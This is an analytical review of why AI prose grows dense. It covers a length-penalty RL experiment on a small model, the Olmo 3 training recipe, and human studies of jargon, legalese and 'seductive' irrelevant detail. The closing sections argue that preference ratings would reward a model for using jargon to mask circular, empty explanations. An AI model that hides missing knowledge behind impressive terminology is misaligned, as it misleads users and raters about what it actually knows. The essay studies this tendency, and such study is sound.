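Translation programs favour common phrasing, so they would make anyone's unusual wording somewhat more ordinary. But text from the small models (the Llama models and the Olmo base model) changed little after round-trip translation, so the method alone cannot explain the larger effects in the other models.

Two comparisons within model families bear on the cause. In the Olmo family, the round-trip effects on rare word pairs and perplexity grew from the base model to the instruct model to the think model, which resembled the frontier models. In the Claude family, Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three kinds of text), and in eight of these the margins of error did not overlap. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes that readability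 is a training choice. The Opus result shows that a newer model need not be denser than its predecessor, but it doesn't show what Anthropic changed or whether the change was deliberate.

### A small model under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues could not observe a frontier model in training, so they tested their proposed cause on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A description might list "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the thing and "the kids" as the recipients. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter.

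The training items used four such choices. In three, one version was a token shorter, as in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". The fourth, "picked up the book" against "picked the book up", was a control with versions of equal length. The reward was 1 for a correct and properly formatted sentence, minus λ for each token. The researchers tried four values of λ from 0 to 0.1, with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and ran each combination three times.

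At each step the model wrote 16 sentences for each of several descriptions, and training compared each sentence's reward with the average for its description. Suppose λ is 0.01 and all 16 sentences are correct, but half have 9 tokens and half have 10. The shorter ones get a reward of 0.91 and the longer ones 0.90, so the average is 0.905. Each reward is just 0.005 from the average, but the rewards differ only because of length, so the comparison always favours the shorter sentences.

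The drift penalty limits how far this can go. If β is the strength of that penalty and Δ is the number of tokens saved, the ideal end point of training satisfies

$$\log\frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} = \log\frac{P_0(\text{short})}{P_0(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $P_0$ stands for the starting model's probabilities. Take a model that starts with no preference and can save one token, and let β be 0.04, the value in the experiment. It would end up choosing the short version 56% of the time at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1. Without a drift penalty β is zero and the equation has no finite solution, so the preference can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

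The results followed this pattern. With the drift penalty, the preference for short versions rose gradually as λ increased. Without it, even the smallest length penalty led the model to omit the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People include or omit it depending on context, for instance including it when what follows is hard to predict. When the researchers removed both penalties, the three runs ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, as expected if drift has no direction.

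The habit carried over to some constructions that the training had not included. The model also began to drop "that" in phrases such as "sure (that) the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so (that) we could follow along". It carried over much less to unrelated constructions:

| Untrained choice | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|
| "the old house's roof" or "the roof of the old house" | More short versions, but only without the drift penalty |
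| "a falling branch hit it" or "it was hit by a falling branch" | No shift |
| "to catch the train" or "in order to catch the train" | No shift |
| "all the cookies" or "all of the cookies" | Little room to shift, since the starting model nearly always chose the short version |

So the model learned to leave out "that" and use a few other shortcuts, rather than to write as briefly as possible in general. A frontier model trains for much longer on far more varied tasks and might generalise more widely, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

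### Whether the cause explains the prose

Clark and colleagues counted features that tend to slow readers down but did not measure reading time or comprehension, which is the most important gap in the study. A sentence can take slightly longer to read and still be clear. Many of their examples are ordinary English, such as "cushions price spikes", "money market funds" and "the cell phone policy you are considering", so a high count could come from a compact, idiomatic style as well as from a confusing one. The features also leave out much of what people mean by jargon. Counting unattested word pairs would catch some invented labels, but no measure records whether the reader knows a term or whether the answer explains it.

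The training experiment has a similar gap. Its short sentences are not hard to read, and "He mailed the kids a book" is arguably the more natural version. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely, but it didn't test whether the penalty also produces odd verbs, inanimate subjects or stacked nouns.

Some of those features may have another source. Physics arXiv Blog observes that each one makes prose punchy and vibrant on its own and becomes tiresome only in a continuous stream. A rater comparing two short replies might well prefer the livelier one. In that case, raters' tastes would have produced "The whole conversation is eating its own tail", and its brevity would be incidental.

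The Olmo models allow a closer test, because their developers published the training recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025). The progression from base to instruct to think seems to suggest that prose becomes denser as verifiable rewards play a larger part. The recipe does not fit this reading well, for several reasons:

- The instruct model is not a stage on the way to the think model. Its developers started from an early version of the think model, then gave it further examples to imitate, preference training and its own round of reinforcement learning. That round drew on about 172,000 prompts, against about 105,000 for the think model.
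- The think model had no length penalty. The developers tried a reward for controlling length, found that it didn't help and left it out. Responses could run to 32,000 tokens, and their average length rose slowly over most of the training.
- The instruct model did face pressure to be concise. In the chat part of its preference data, the developers kept only pairs of answers that differed by no more than 100 tokens, so that it would not learn to prefer long ones. Yet it showed weaker effects than the think model.
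- Neither model trained without a judge. About a fifth of the think model's reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, and an AI judge scored the responses for quality.

If a length penalty were the main cause, the think model should have shown the smaller effect of the two. It may instead have learned its style by imitation, because its developers first trained it on reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. People's working notes, which also drop articles and verbs, are another possible source. The comparison also has a small technical flaw, because the think model's software discarded the study's instruction to be natural in a casual conversation. The Olmo progression is still evidence that these features enter mostly after pretraining, but it cannot separate the effect of verifiable rewards from that of imitation or preference training.

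Clark and colleagues also argue that human feedback seems an unlikely source of pressure to compress, because earlier research found that training on human preferences rewards longer answers. *Olmo 3* reports the same tendency in AI judges. This is a fair objection to the idea that raters reward shorthand, but it leaves open whether people's preferences make answers harder to understand in ways unrelated to brevity. A rater who rewards a long answer with many points may also be rewarding sentences packed with nouns, a known trait of instruction-tuned models. Raters could also reward decorative jargon, which doesn't shorten a text.

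## The view that preference training favours clear answers

Sceptics argue that jargon takes more effort to read. A rater comparing two answers about stale bread has to read both, and the one full of words like "retrogradation" takes longer and leaves the rater less sure what to do with the bread. If the rater is told to choose the more helpful answer, they have an obvious reason to choose the plainer one. On this view, preference training should remove jargon.

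Preference training can favour clear answers even if the raters have no special knowledge. In the worked example of selection, a judge who could barely check content ($a = 0.2$) and liked jargon ($b = 0.3$) made answers 0.20 less useful to readers. If the same judge dislikes jargon just as strongly ($b = -0.3$), picking the best of 16 answers cuts jargon by 1.47 standard deviations, improves content as much as before and raises usefulness by 2.16. Much of the dispute between the rater explanation and the sceptical view is therefore about whether raters like or dislike jargon.

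Developers also have a commercial reason to keep answers clear, because customers who can't follow a model may complain or switch to a competitor. Clark and colleagues measured a drop in density between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, as one would expect if complaints had an effect, though the drop may have had another cause. But developers can't tell from a cancelled subscription which sentence confused the customer, and someone who hands over a whole coding task may care only whether the code runs.

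Sceptics can also defend many of the technical terms that remain, because they are often the most exact answer. "Atrial fibrillation" names one of several conditions that "irregular heartbeat" covers, and a patient who knows the name can look it up. In Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, the law professor Jeremy Telman makes a similar case for traditional contract wording. Courts have already interpreted it, so a lawyer who changes it is "rolling the dice" on how a court will read the new version. Eric Martínez, who studies legal language, replies that if the old wording were so safe, people might not have challenged it in court.

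A precise term can put off readers who don't know it, and defining it may not be enough to prevent this. *Don't dumb it down*, an article on COVID-19 communication, reviews experiments in which jargon made people more likely to disregard and resist a text even when it was defined. If raters react the same way, they will probably mark down answers that use jargon, even those that explain it.

### Long words and the judged intelligence of writers

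Many writers expect long words to impress. In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether the strategy works. Three of the experiments varied the vocabulary of a text and asked Stanford students to judge the writer:

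| Text | Students | Judgement | Plainer version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission essays | 71 | Admit the applicant? (−7 to 7) | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, with his name | 39, shared with the next row | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, anonymous | | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology dissertation abstract | 85 | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 4.26 |

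Oppenheimer made the harder versions of the admission essays by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A thesaurus can pick the wrong word, so the students may have been reacting to clumsy writing. The Descartes experiment avoided this problem by using two published translations of the same paragraph, but one translator may have been better. Oppenheimer therefore used the thesaurus to replace long words in the sociology abstract with shorter ones. The altered version did better than the original, so clumsy substitution cannot explain all the results.

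The statistics are borderline, though Oppenheimer calls the effect "extremely robust". A result usually counts as reliable if the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance would be below 0.05 if vocabulary had no effect. The test reported for the three versions of the admission essays, F(2, 70) = 2.46, gives a probability of about 0.09, although Oppenheimer reports it as below 0.05. The reported correlation between complexity and acceptance in the same experiment, −0.24, gives about 0.04. The main result for Descartes gives about 0.06, and the one for the sociology abstract gives almost exactly 0.05. Three small experiments with results in the same direction are better evidence than one, but they aren't conclusive.

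Two further experiments suggest why readers might penalise long words. In one, students rated an essay's writer as less intelligent when the essay was in a hard-to-read font (4.04 against 4.50), so difficulty alone can lower a writer's rating. In the other, students rated the writer as more intelligent when low printer toner had made the text faint and streaky (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer proposes that readers who notice an irrelevant cause of the difficulty try to allow for it and overcorrect.

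This could matter for technical answers, because a rater who struggles with an explanation of a heart condition may blame the difficulty on cardiology rather than on the writing. The toner experiment shows that readers don't always mark down a text that is hard to read, though it doesn't show that raters excuse technical answers in this way.

Oppenheimer also warns that Stanford students could probably understand the long words with some effort, and that specialists might take a lack of jargon as a sign that the writer is an outsider. An experiment in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* is closer to the situation of someone asking a chatbot about their health. Non-experts read arguments about medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words instead. After reading the plainer version, they agreed more with the claims, trusted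 their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert.

If these readers rated a model's answers, their ratings would push it towards plain language but not necessarily towards the truth, because judging the claims took the same medical knowledge in either version.

### What lawyers think of legal language

Contracts offer a test with professional readers. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson began with a 2022 study of about 10 million words. According to its abstract on beSpacific, rare jargon and interrupted sentences were far more common in contracts than in nine other kinds of English. An interrupted sentence has a clause in the middle, as in "The tenant, which means any person whose name appears in the schedule, shall pay the rent." Some of the jargon was merely decorative, such as Law Gazette's example of "ab initio", which could be "from the start".

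According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, people without legal training typically recalled about 38% of a legal text, but 45% to 50% of a plain version. In a later study, lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal text and more than 50% of the plain one. Untrained readers therefore recalled about as much of the plain version as lawyers did of the legal text.

The researchers then asked more than 100 other lawyers to rate the documents. These lawyers considered the plain versions better overall, just as enforceable and more likely to win a client's agreement. They were also more willing to hire whoever wrote the plain version. The hiring result matters most here because it reflects a judgement of the writer's competence, and professionals might have been expected to favour a writer who sounded like one of them.

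Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objects in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the difficult text made the comparison too easy. A sample of it included "inter se" and "scienter", which Adams found in only 21 and 13 of the contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". Adams considers the supposedly simple version ordinary legalese. If so, the lawyers may have chosen familiar legalese over an absurd version of it, and the study can't show that they would prefer plain English.

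Also, the lawyers in the study could tell what the hard version meant, whereas the rater explanation is about people who can't. The lawyers' ratings count against the idea that difficult prose impresses everyone, but not against the idea that it impresses laypeople.

A difficult style can persist even if its readers dislike it. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 people, who needed no legal background, to write either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about someone committing it. Another 80 wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of that law for foreign visitors. In both experiments, people put more clauses in the middle of sentences when writing laws than when writing the other texts. The researchers suggest that people did this to signal the law's authority, as the odd wording of a magic spell signals its power.

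This complicates the sceptical view. If people write convoluted prose when they want to sound official, a model can learn the habit from their texts without any rater rewarding it, and preference training would then have to remove it. The habit also suggests that people associate convoluted language with authority, which is one of the rater explanation's assumptions.

### A weak study of AI answers

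All this evidence comes from text that people wrote for other purposes. *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) appears to fill this gap. It suggests that developers are optimising AI systems for "apparent sophistication" in ways that worsen communication, and reports that users prefer short answers with sources. In a comparison of five AI search systems, 47% of participants preferred Otus Web and 4% preferred ChatGPT.

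The design gives little reason to trust these figures. Esposito puts the number of participants at "10,000 (est.)", although he should be able to count the responses he collected. The paper analyses answers to a single question, "What is ArXiv?", and includes no statistical tests. Otus Web, the winner, is a product of Esposito's company.

Even if the figures were right, they would not show that users reject complex language. ChatGPT's answer was the easiest of the five to read on the Flesch scale, which is based on word and sentence length. It scored 55, against 45 for Otus Web. It was also the longest, at 466 words against 113 for Otus Web, so the participants may have disliked length or heavy formatting. The paper doesn't examine how any of the systems were trained, so it cannot support its hypothesis about the cause, and it deserves almost no weight on either side.

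### Whether readers are only tired of the style

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee known as roon argued that AI prose was no worse than before, and that readers were complaining because they had grown tired of its mannerisms. This argument doesn't depend on what raters prefer, but if it is right, there may be no recent decline to explain.

Some readers describe this kind of fatigue. In *I Think I Have LLM Burnout*, Scollon (2026), a software developer, describes spending hours a day with AI text and starting to dread it. Scollon complains of factual errors, but also of emphatic fragments, emojis and stock phrases, none of which would be seriously annoying alone. "The problem is repetition," Scollon writes. Scollon never suggests that the text is hard to understand.

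Raters who judge one pair of answers at a time would hardly notice such repetition, so they could favour clear answers and still help train a model whose style tires readers.

One reply is that the prose has changed. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, published by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that Claude's score for mannered prose has risen 19% since Opus 4. Readers may be more tired of the mannerisms partly because there are more of them. But the score measures style, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the text is harder to follow.

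Another reply is that overexposure can't explain the constructions that Clark and colleagues counted, because a reader's mood doesn't change a text's grammar. But they mostly compared AI prose with human writing or paraphrases, so their results are better evidence that the prose is unusual than that it has got worse.

Overexposure is least convincing as an explanation for why readers fail to understand AI answers. One programmer complained online that it can take hours to work out what a "load-bearing pinned gate" is. A reader seeing such a label for the first time can't be tired of it, and repetition would normally make it easier to understand. If fatigue were the whole explanation, people who had hardly ever used AI would easily understand the same answers.

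### When readers admire what they understood less

If raters regularly chose the answer they had understood less, that would seriously weaken the sceptical view. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) comes close to finding this, although its first result favours the sceptics. The journal *PNAS* asks researchers to summarise their papers for readers outside their field. Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 papers and the same instructions. GPT-4's summaries used a higher proportion of common words than the researchers' own (75.5% against 69.8%) and scored as easier to read.

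GPT-4 had been through preference training, so such training doesn't prevent a model from writing more plainly than experts when the task calls for it. But the comparison didn't include a version of GPT-4 from before that training, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Markowitz then showed people a mixture of the two kinds of summary, choosing pairs that differed most in their use of common words. Readers rated the authors on a scale from 1 to 7:

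| Judgement of the author | GPT-4 summary | Researchers' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, 274 readers | 4.70 | 4.42 |
| Intelligence, same readers | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| Trustworthiness, 250 other readers | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Intelligence, same readers | 5.07 | 5.24 |

Both groups rated the scientist as slightly less intelligent after reading the plain summaries, a statistically reliable difference in the opposite direction to Oppenheimer's. The difference in trustworthiness was reliable only in the first group. The second group also understood the plain summaries better on one of two measures. When they explained each study in their own words, their explanations were more accurate after the plain summaries (an average score of 0.92 against 0.72, graded by two language models), but a multiple-choice question showed no reliable difference.

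These readers were judging authors, not choosing between answers, and the two kinds of summary may have differed in content as well as wording. Sceptics can fairly reply that raters in preference training choose the better answer, not the writer who seems cleverer, and that readers found the plain summaries clearer and, in one group, more trustworthy. That reply works only if raters can judge an answer's quality without being swayed by how clever its writer seems. The crowdworkers in Hosking's experiments often failed to separate such judgements, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators chose the answer with jargon slightly more than half the time. However, jargon may raise satisfaction only under certain conditions. Even if raters consistently preferred clarity, the model might not learn that preference, since reward models' scores for jargon sometimes differ from the majority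 preference among humans.

A rater who picks the more accurate answer has made a good choice, even if that answer is harder to follow. The sceptical view fails if raters prefer the harder of two equally accurate answers, a separate test shows that they understood it less, and this happens often enough to affect what the model learns.

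## Do people rate explanations with jargon more highly?

Studies of jargon in scientific explanations seem to conflict. Some found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, and others found that it makes them harder to understand. In the first group, researchers mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked people how satisfying they were. In the second, they mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, varied all of these conditions in nine experiments with 6,698 participants recruited online. Their study is the most direct evidence on whether lay raters like jargon.

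### Circular, minimal and complete explanations

The first three experiments had about 730 participants each and covered the same three phenomena: the light candy gives off when crushed, the crystals known as wine diamonds, and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer.

One experiment used circular explanations, which merely restate what they are supposed to explain. The plain version for the candy was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Cruz and Lombrozo made two jargon versions of it. One added jargon to the plain text, so that "charged leptons collide" as the candy breaks and the light comes "in the form of electromagnetic waves". The other replaced plain words with jargon and stayed about the same length: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Most readers would learn nothing from either jargon version about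 why crushed candy gives off light.

Another experiment used minimal explanations, which give part of a mechanism, and the third used complete ones. The complete candy explanation says that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and that the sugar's discharges release energy that can reappear as visible light.

Each participant read about all three phenomena, one in plain words, one with added jargon and one with substituted jargon, and rated each text from 1 to 7. The table gives the average for the plain version and the change that jargon made:

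| Explanation | Satisfaction: plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted | Comprehensibility: plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The changes of −0.02, −0.08 and −0.10 are too small to distinguish from no effect. All the others are reliable.

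Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, whether the researchers added it or substituted it for other words. The 0.40 is the better estimate of jargon's own effect, because the texts with added jargon were also longer (20 to 22 words, compared with 10 to 15). The benefit disappeared with minimal and complete explanations, where substituted jargon made people less satisfied. This agrees with Oppenheimer's finding that long words in otherwise sound texts lower readers' opinion of the writer.

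People didn't find any kind of explanation easier to follow when it contained jargon. Jargon made them more satisfied with circular explanations, but in the substituted version they also found these harder to follow. The ratings therefore don't support the claim in Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), a magazine article about the study, that jargon can make an explanation seem more understandable at first glance.

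Circular texts with added jargon were still rated lower than plain, complete texts, averaging about 3.5 compared with 4.4. Adding jargon closed roughly two-fifths of the difference between plain circular texts and plain complete ones, although this estimate compares separate groups of participants.

Vague wording may satisfy readers at least as well as jargon. The minimal explanation for the candles attributes cancer to "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes", which is hardly more informative than the circular version. Yet the minimal texts without jargon had an average rating of 3.91, higher than the circular texts with jargon. That average also includes the other two phenomena, so it is only weak evidence that vague wording satisfies readers.

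### How jargon covers a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that even lay readers notice when a circular explanation leaves something out. If the explanation contains an unfamiliar technical term, readers assume that the term stands for the missing part. Someone who reads that candles affect "base excision repair" in bladder cells supposes that this process connects candles to cancer. A complete explanation has no such gap, so the term only makes it harder to read.

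To test this, the researchers asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps. The explanations covered five phenomena, including the greenhouse gases that food waste produces in landfills. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 and made them seem more complete. It did not detectably change satisfaction with complete explanations.

A mediation analysis then estimated how much of jargon's effect on satisfaction came through perceived gaps. For circular explanations, the effect through perceived gaps was 0.48 and the remainder was 0.37, so perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the total. This kind of analysis can't establish which judgement came first. Participants gave both ratings on the same page, and people who liked an explanation for some other reason may have reported fewer gaps in it.

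Some readers may also have learned something from the terms. Electrons are charged leptons, so "charged leptons collide" gives a physicist a hint of a mechanism. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore repeated the test with invented words:

- For 509 people they rearranged the letters of the real terms, turning "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis".
- For another 1,012 people they put the explanations into mock social media posts and used more natural-sounding inventions, such as "bensatonicity" for "base excision repair". Each person rated a single post.

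The invented words also raised satisfaction and reduced perceived gaps, and this time the reduction in perceived gaps accounted for nearly all of the increase in satisfaction. So a meaningless word can make readers more satisfied with an explanation. The effect was smaller than with real jargon, though. Adding the two parts of each mediation analysis gives a total of about 0.42 for the rearranged words and 0.29 for the posts, compared with 0.85 for real terms. Real terms may convey a little information, or some readers may have found the invented ones odd.

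The researchers also considered whether jargon makes the writer seem expert, so that readers give the text more credit. Perceived expertise may contribute, since jargon raised it somewhat more for circular explanations than for complete ones, but it can't account for the whole pattern. Jargon raised it for complete explanations too, so if perceived expertise were what satisfied readers, jargon should have made both kinds of explanation more satisfying.

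This narrows the rater explanation, because in these experiments a sign of expertise increased satisfaction only when the reader had noticed that something was missing. The reader also has to trust that the term is legitimate and relevant. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that a better-informed or more sceptical audience might respond differently.

They also point out that the readers' reaction may be rational. A person who doesn't know what base excision repair is can reasonably assume that someone else does, and treat the term as a placeholder for that knowledge. In several of the experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before accepting the explanation, which is usually sensible.

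### Follow-up questions and attempts to explain

If jargon makes explanations more satisfying by hiding what they leave out, its effect should shrink when people notice the omission. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds trying to answer a question about it, and rated it again. For candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, and only the complete explanation contained the answer. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before people tried to answer the question and 0.55 points after. Its effect on complete explanations was small to begin with and did not reliably change.

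In another experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, and then tried to explain each phenomenon in their own words. Jargon's advantage in the ratings fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

Both exercises therefore removed roughly half of the effect. Neither experiment included people who rated the texts twice without doing an exercise, and in both, satisfaction with the plain circular texts rose slightly at the second rating, so part of the reduction may have come from rating the texts a second time. Raters who move straight from one pair of answers to the next do neither exercise, though researchers could add both to tests of models.

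Reading jargon also made people overrate what they had learned relative to those who read plain text. Before writing their own explanation, participants expected others to rate it about 0.8 points higher if they had read the version with jargon. After they wrote it, the difference was about 0.2. Cruz and Lombrozo excluded people who had, for example, copied an answer or used a chatbot, and found that only 22.3% of the remaining explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon.

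In the last experiment, 421 new participants rated these non-experts' explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those based on plain texts, while those that had lost it scored about the same as the plain-text ones. Jargon can therefore impress readers even when it is passed on by someone with no expertise. However, writers who remembered the terms may also have written better explanations in other ways, so the jargon may not account for the whole 0.92-point difference.

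People in every condition underestimated how well others would rate their explanations, although the researchers had expected those who read jargon to overestimate this. Jargon did affect how well people could tell their better explanations from their worse ones. Among people who had read jargon and did not repeat it, the ratings they expected before writing were essentially unrelated to the ratings they received (a correlation of 0.06). The ratings they expected after writing were only weakly related to the actual ones (0.16).

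### Older experiments and their replications

In the best-known experiment on empty expertise, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) had an actor, introduced as "Doctor Fox", lecture on the use of mathematical game theory in training doctors. They had coached him to combine double talk, made-up words and contradictions with jokes and an engaging manner. The audience rated the lecture favourably, and the researchers concluded that it had given them an illusion of learning. But the researchers had not tested the listeners or asked them how much they had learned, as Ware and Williams acknowledged in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974).

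Ware and Williams then filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. They varied how many points of substance it contained and whether the delivery was lively or flat. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question test:

| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | Rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
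| Lively | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, the ratings did not reliably reflect how much the lecture covered. Students rated the lively lecture that covered 4 points at least as highly as the flat one that covered 26. They also did equally well on the test after either lecture, so the ratings were less misleading than they look. The lively delivery seems to have helped students learn, or at least try harder on the test.

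Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several new groups of students. Each group rated the lecture favourably, but the students had simply enjoyed it and did not believe that they had learned anything. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that the audience was deceived, although a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour the lecture whether or not it was. These studies are weak evidence about jargon, because the original lecture combined jargon with charm, and the follow-up varied charm and content but not vocabulary.

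Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations address the question more directly. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without a superfluous remark about the brain. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one item, about people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The bad explanation just repeats the finding, and the remark attributes it to frontal lobe circuits, based on brain scans. In the 2008 study, such remarks raised the ratings that novices and neuroscience students gave bad explanations, but not those from experts. Experts rated good explanations lower when they contained the remark.

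The general effect has held up. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues summarise, pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among lay people. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience, and stronger for ratings of satisfaction than for judgements of how convincing an argument was.

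The evidence is less clear on whether neuroscience remarks help bad explanations in particular, as the gap-filling account predicts. In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with little expertise, but found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They had also run a simpler version in their classes, where 887 students rated explanations of a single finding from −2 to 2. There, neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and left the bad one's almost unchanged (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it). The drop for the good explanation resembles the one Cruz and Lombrozo found for complete explanations, but there was no clear gain for the bad one.

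The broader claim that people prefer explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, has replicated less reliably. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this preference in three experiments, even though some of their materials were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed attempt. Participants in that study did not even reliably prefer good explanations to bad ones, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect a preference for irrelevant detail.

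Meaningless mathematics can also impress people. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two published abstracts, one about food sharing and one about former prisoners looking for work. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It raised the rating by 4.7 points out of 100 on average, but the effect depended on the reader's field:

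| Field of degree | Readers | Effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two effects are statistically reliable. General experience of research did not protect readers, since the equation had at least as large an effect on people who had read more than 100 research reports as on those who had read between 10 and 100. Well-educated raters may therefore not be immune outside their own subject. This evidence comes from a single experiment that appears to have no direct replication.

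Eriksson's result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Cruz and Lombrozo's, because the abstracts were not empty but real summaries of well-regarded papers. Possibly the difference is that readers were judging research they had seen only in summary, and they may have taken the equation as a sign that the work left out was rigorous.

### What training on lay ratings would reward

Cruz and Lombrozo's averages suggest that a model trained on ratings like these would learn to use plain words when it can give a complete explanation (4.40, against 4.01 with substituted jargon) and to add jargon when it can give only a circular one (3.49, against 2.81 without it). Even with jargon, a circular explanation scores lower than a complete one, so the ratings also reward the model for finding real content. This supports the sceptical view to some extent. But when the model doesn't know the answer, the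 ratings would reward it for using jargon to hide that.

Jargon raises ratings most in circular explanations, where it also does the most harm. It lowers comprehensibility ratings more in complete explanations, but readers of those still have the mechanism on the page and can look up the terms. In a circular explanation, jargon hides the main clue that the mechanism is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon may lead people to stop searching too early. However, it also made people more willing to ask an expert, and the experiments did not follow readers to see which effect is stronger.

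A reward model might not learn when jargon pays and when it doesn't. Suppose that it learns only the average effect, and that a share $p$ of the answers in its training data are empty while the rest are complete. The average effects on satisfaction would then be

$$\text{substituted: } 0.40\,p - 0.39\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{added: } 0.68\,p - 0.08\,(1-p)$$

Substituted jargon would raise average satisfaction only if about half of the answers were empty, which is implausible for current models on ordinary questions. Added jargon would raise it if only about one in ten were empty. That second threshold is uncertain because the estimated effect of added jargon on satisfaction with complete explanations (−0.08) could easily be zero, in which case any empty answers would be enough. Added jargon is also more worrying because raters did not penalise it in complete explanations, even though they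 found those explanations about half a point less comprehensible, so a model could add jargon to every answer and lose almost nothing in satisfaction.

Jargon would have only a modest effect on any single comparison, because ratings of the same text vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, even after allowing for differences between people and topics. If this variation follows a bell curve, a person who rated both versions of a circular explanation independently would score the version with substituted jargon higher about 57% of the time. For a complete explanation, the figure would be about 43%. The 57% happens to match the taste for jargon in the worked example of selection ($b = 0.3$), but that example assumed the taste is the same whatever the content. Here it reverses as the explanation improves.

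Cruz and Lombrozo conjecture that language models may pick up people's liking for jargon from training data and include it by default, and that users would be slow to notice because the jargon appeals to them. They did not test any text written by a commercial chatbot. Their explanations were at most about 70 words long, whereas chat answers often run to several hundred and may define a term further down. Each experiment covered three or five phenomena, all chosen to be unfamiliar. Väth and colleagues found that ratings in their study varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations, so Cruz and Lombrozo might have got different figures with different topics. The comprehensibility scores are also people's own impressions, not results of a comprehension test.

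Most raters in preference training compare answers, but Cruz and Lombrozo's participants rated one text at a time and never saw both a plain and a jargon version of the same explanation. Seeing both might reveal that the jargon adds nothing, or it might make the plain version look incomplete. An experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, summarised in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, came closer to preference training by having people compare good and bad explanations directly. They generally picked the good one, except when the bad explanation contained neuroscience and the good one did not. In a further experiment, any mention of the brain swayed people as much as technical terms did, so the effect may have come from the appeal to neuroscience rather than the vocabulary.

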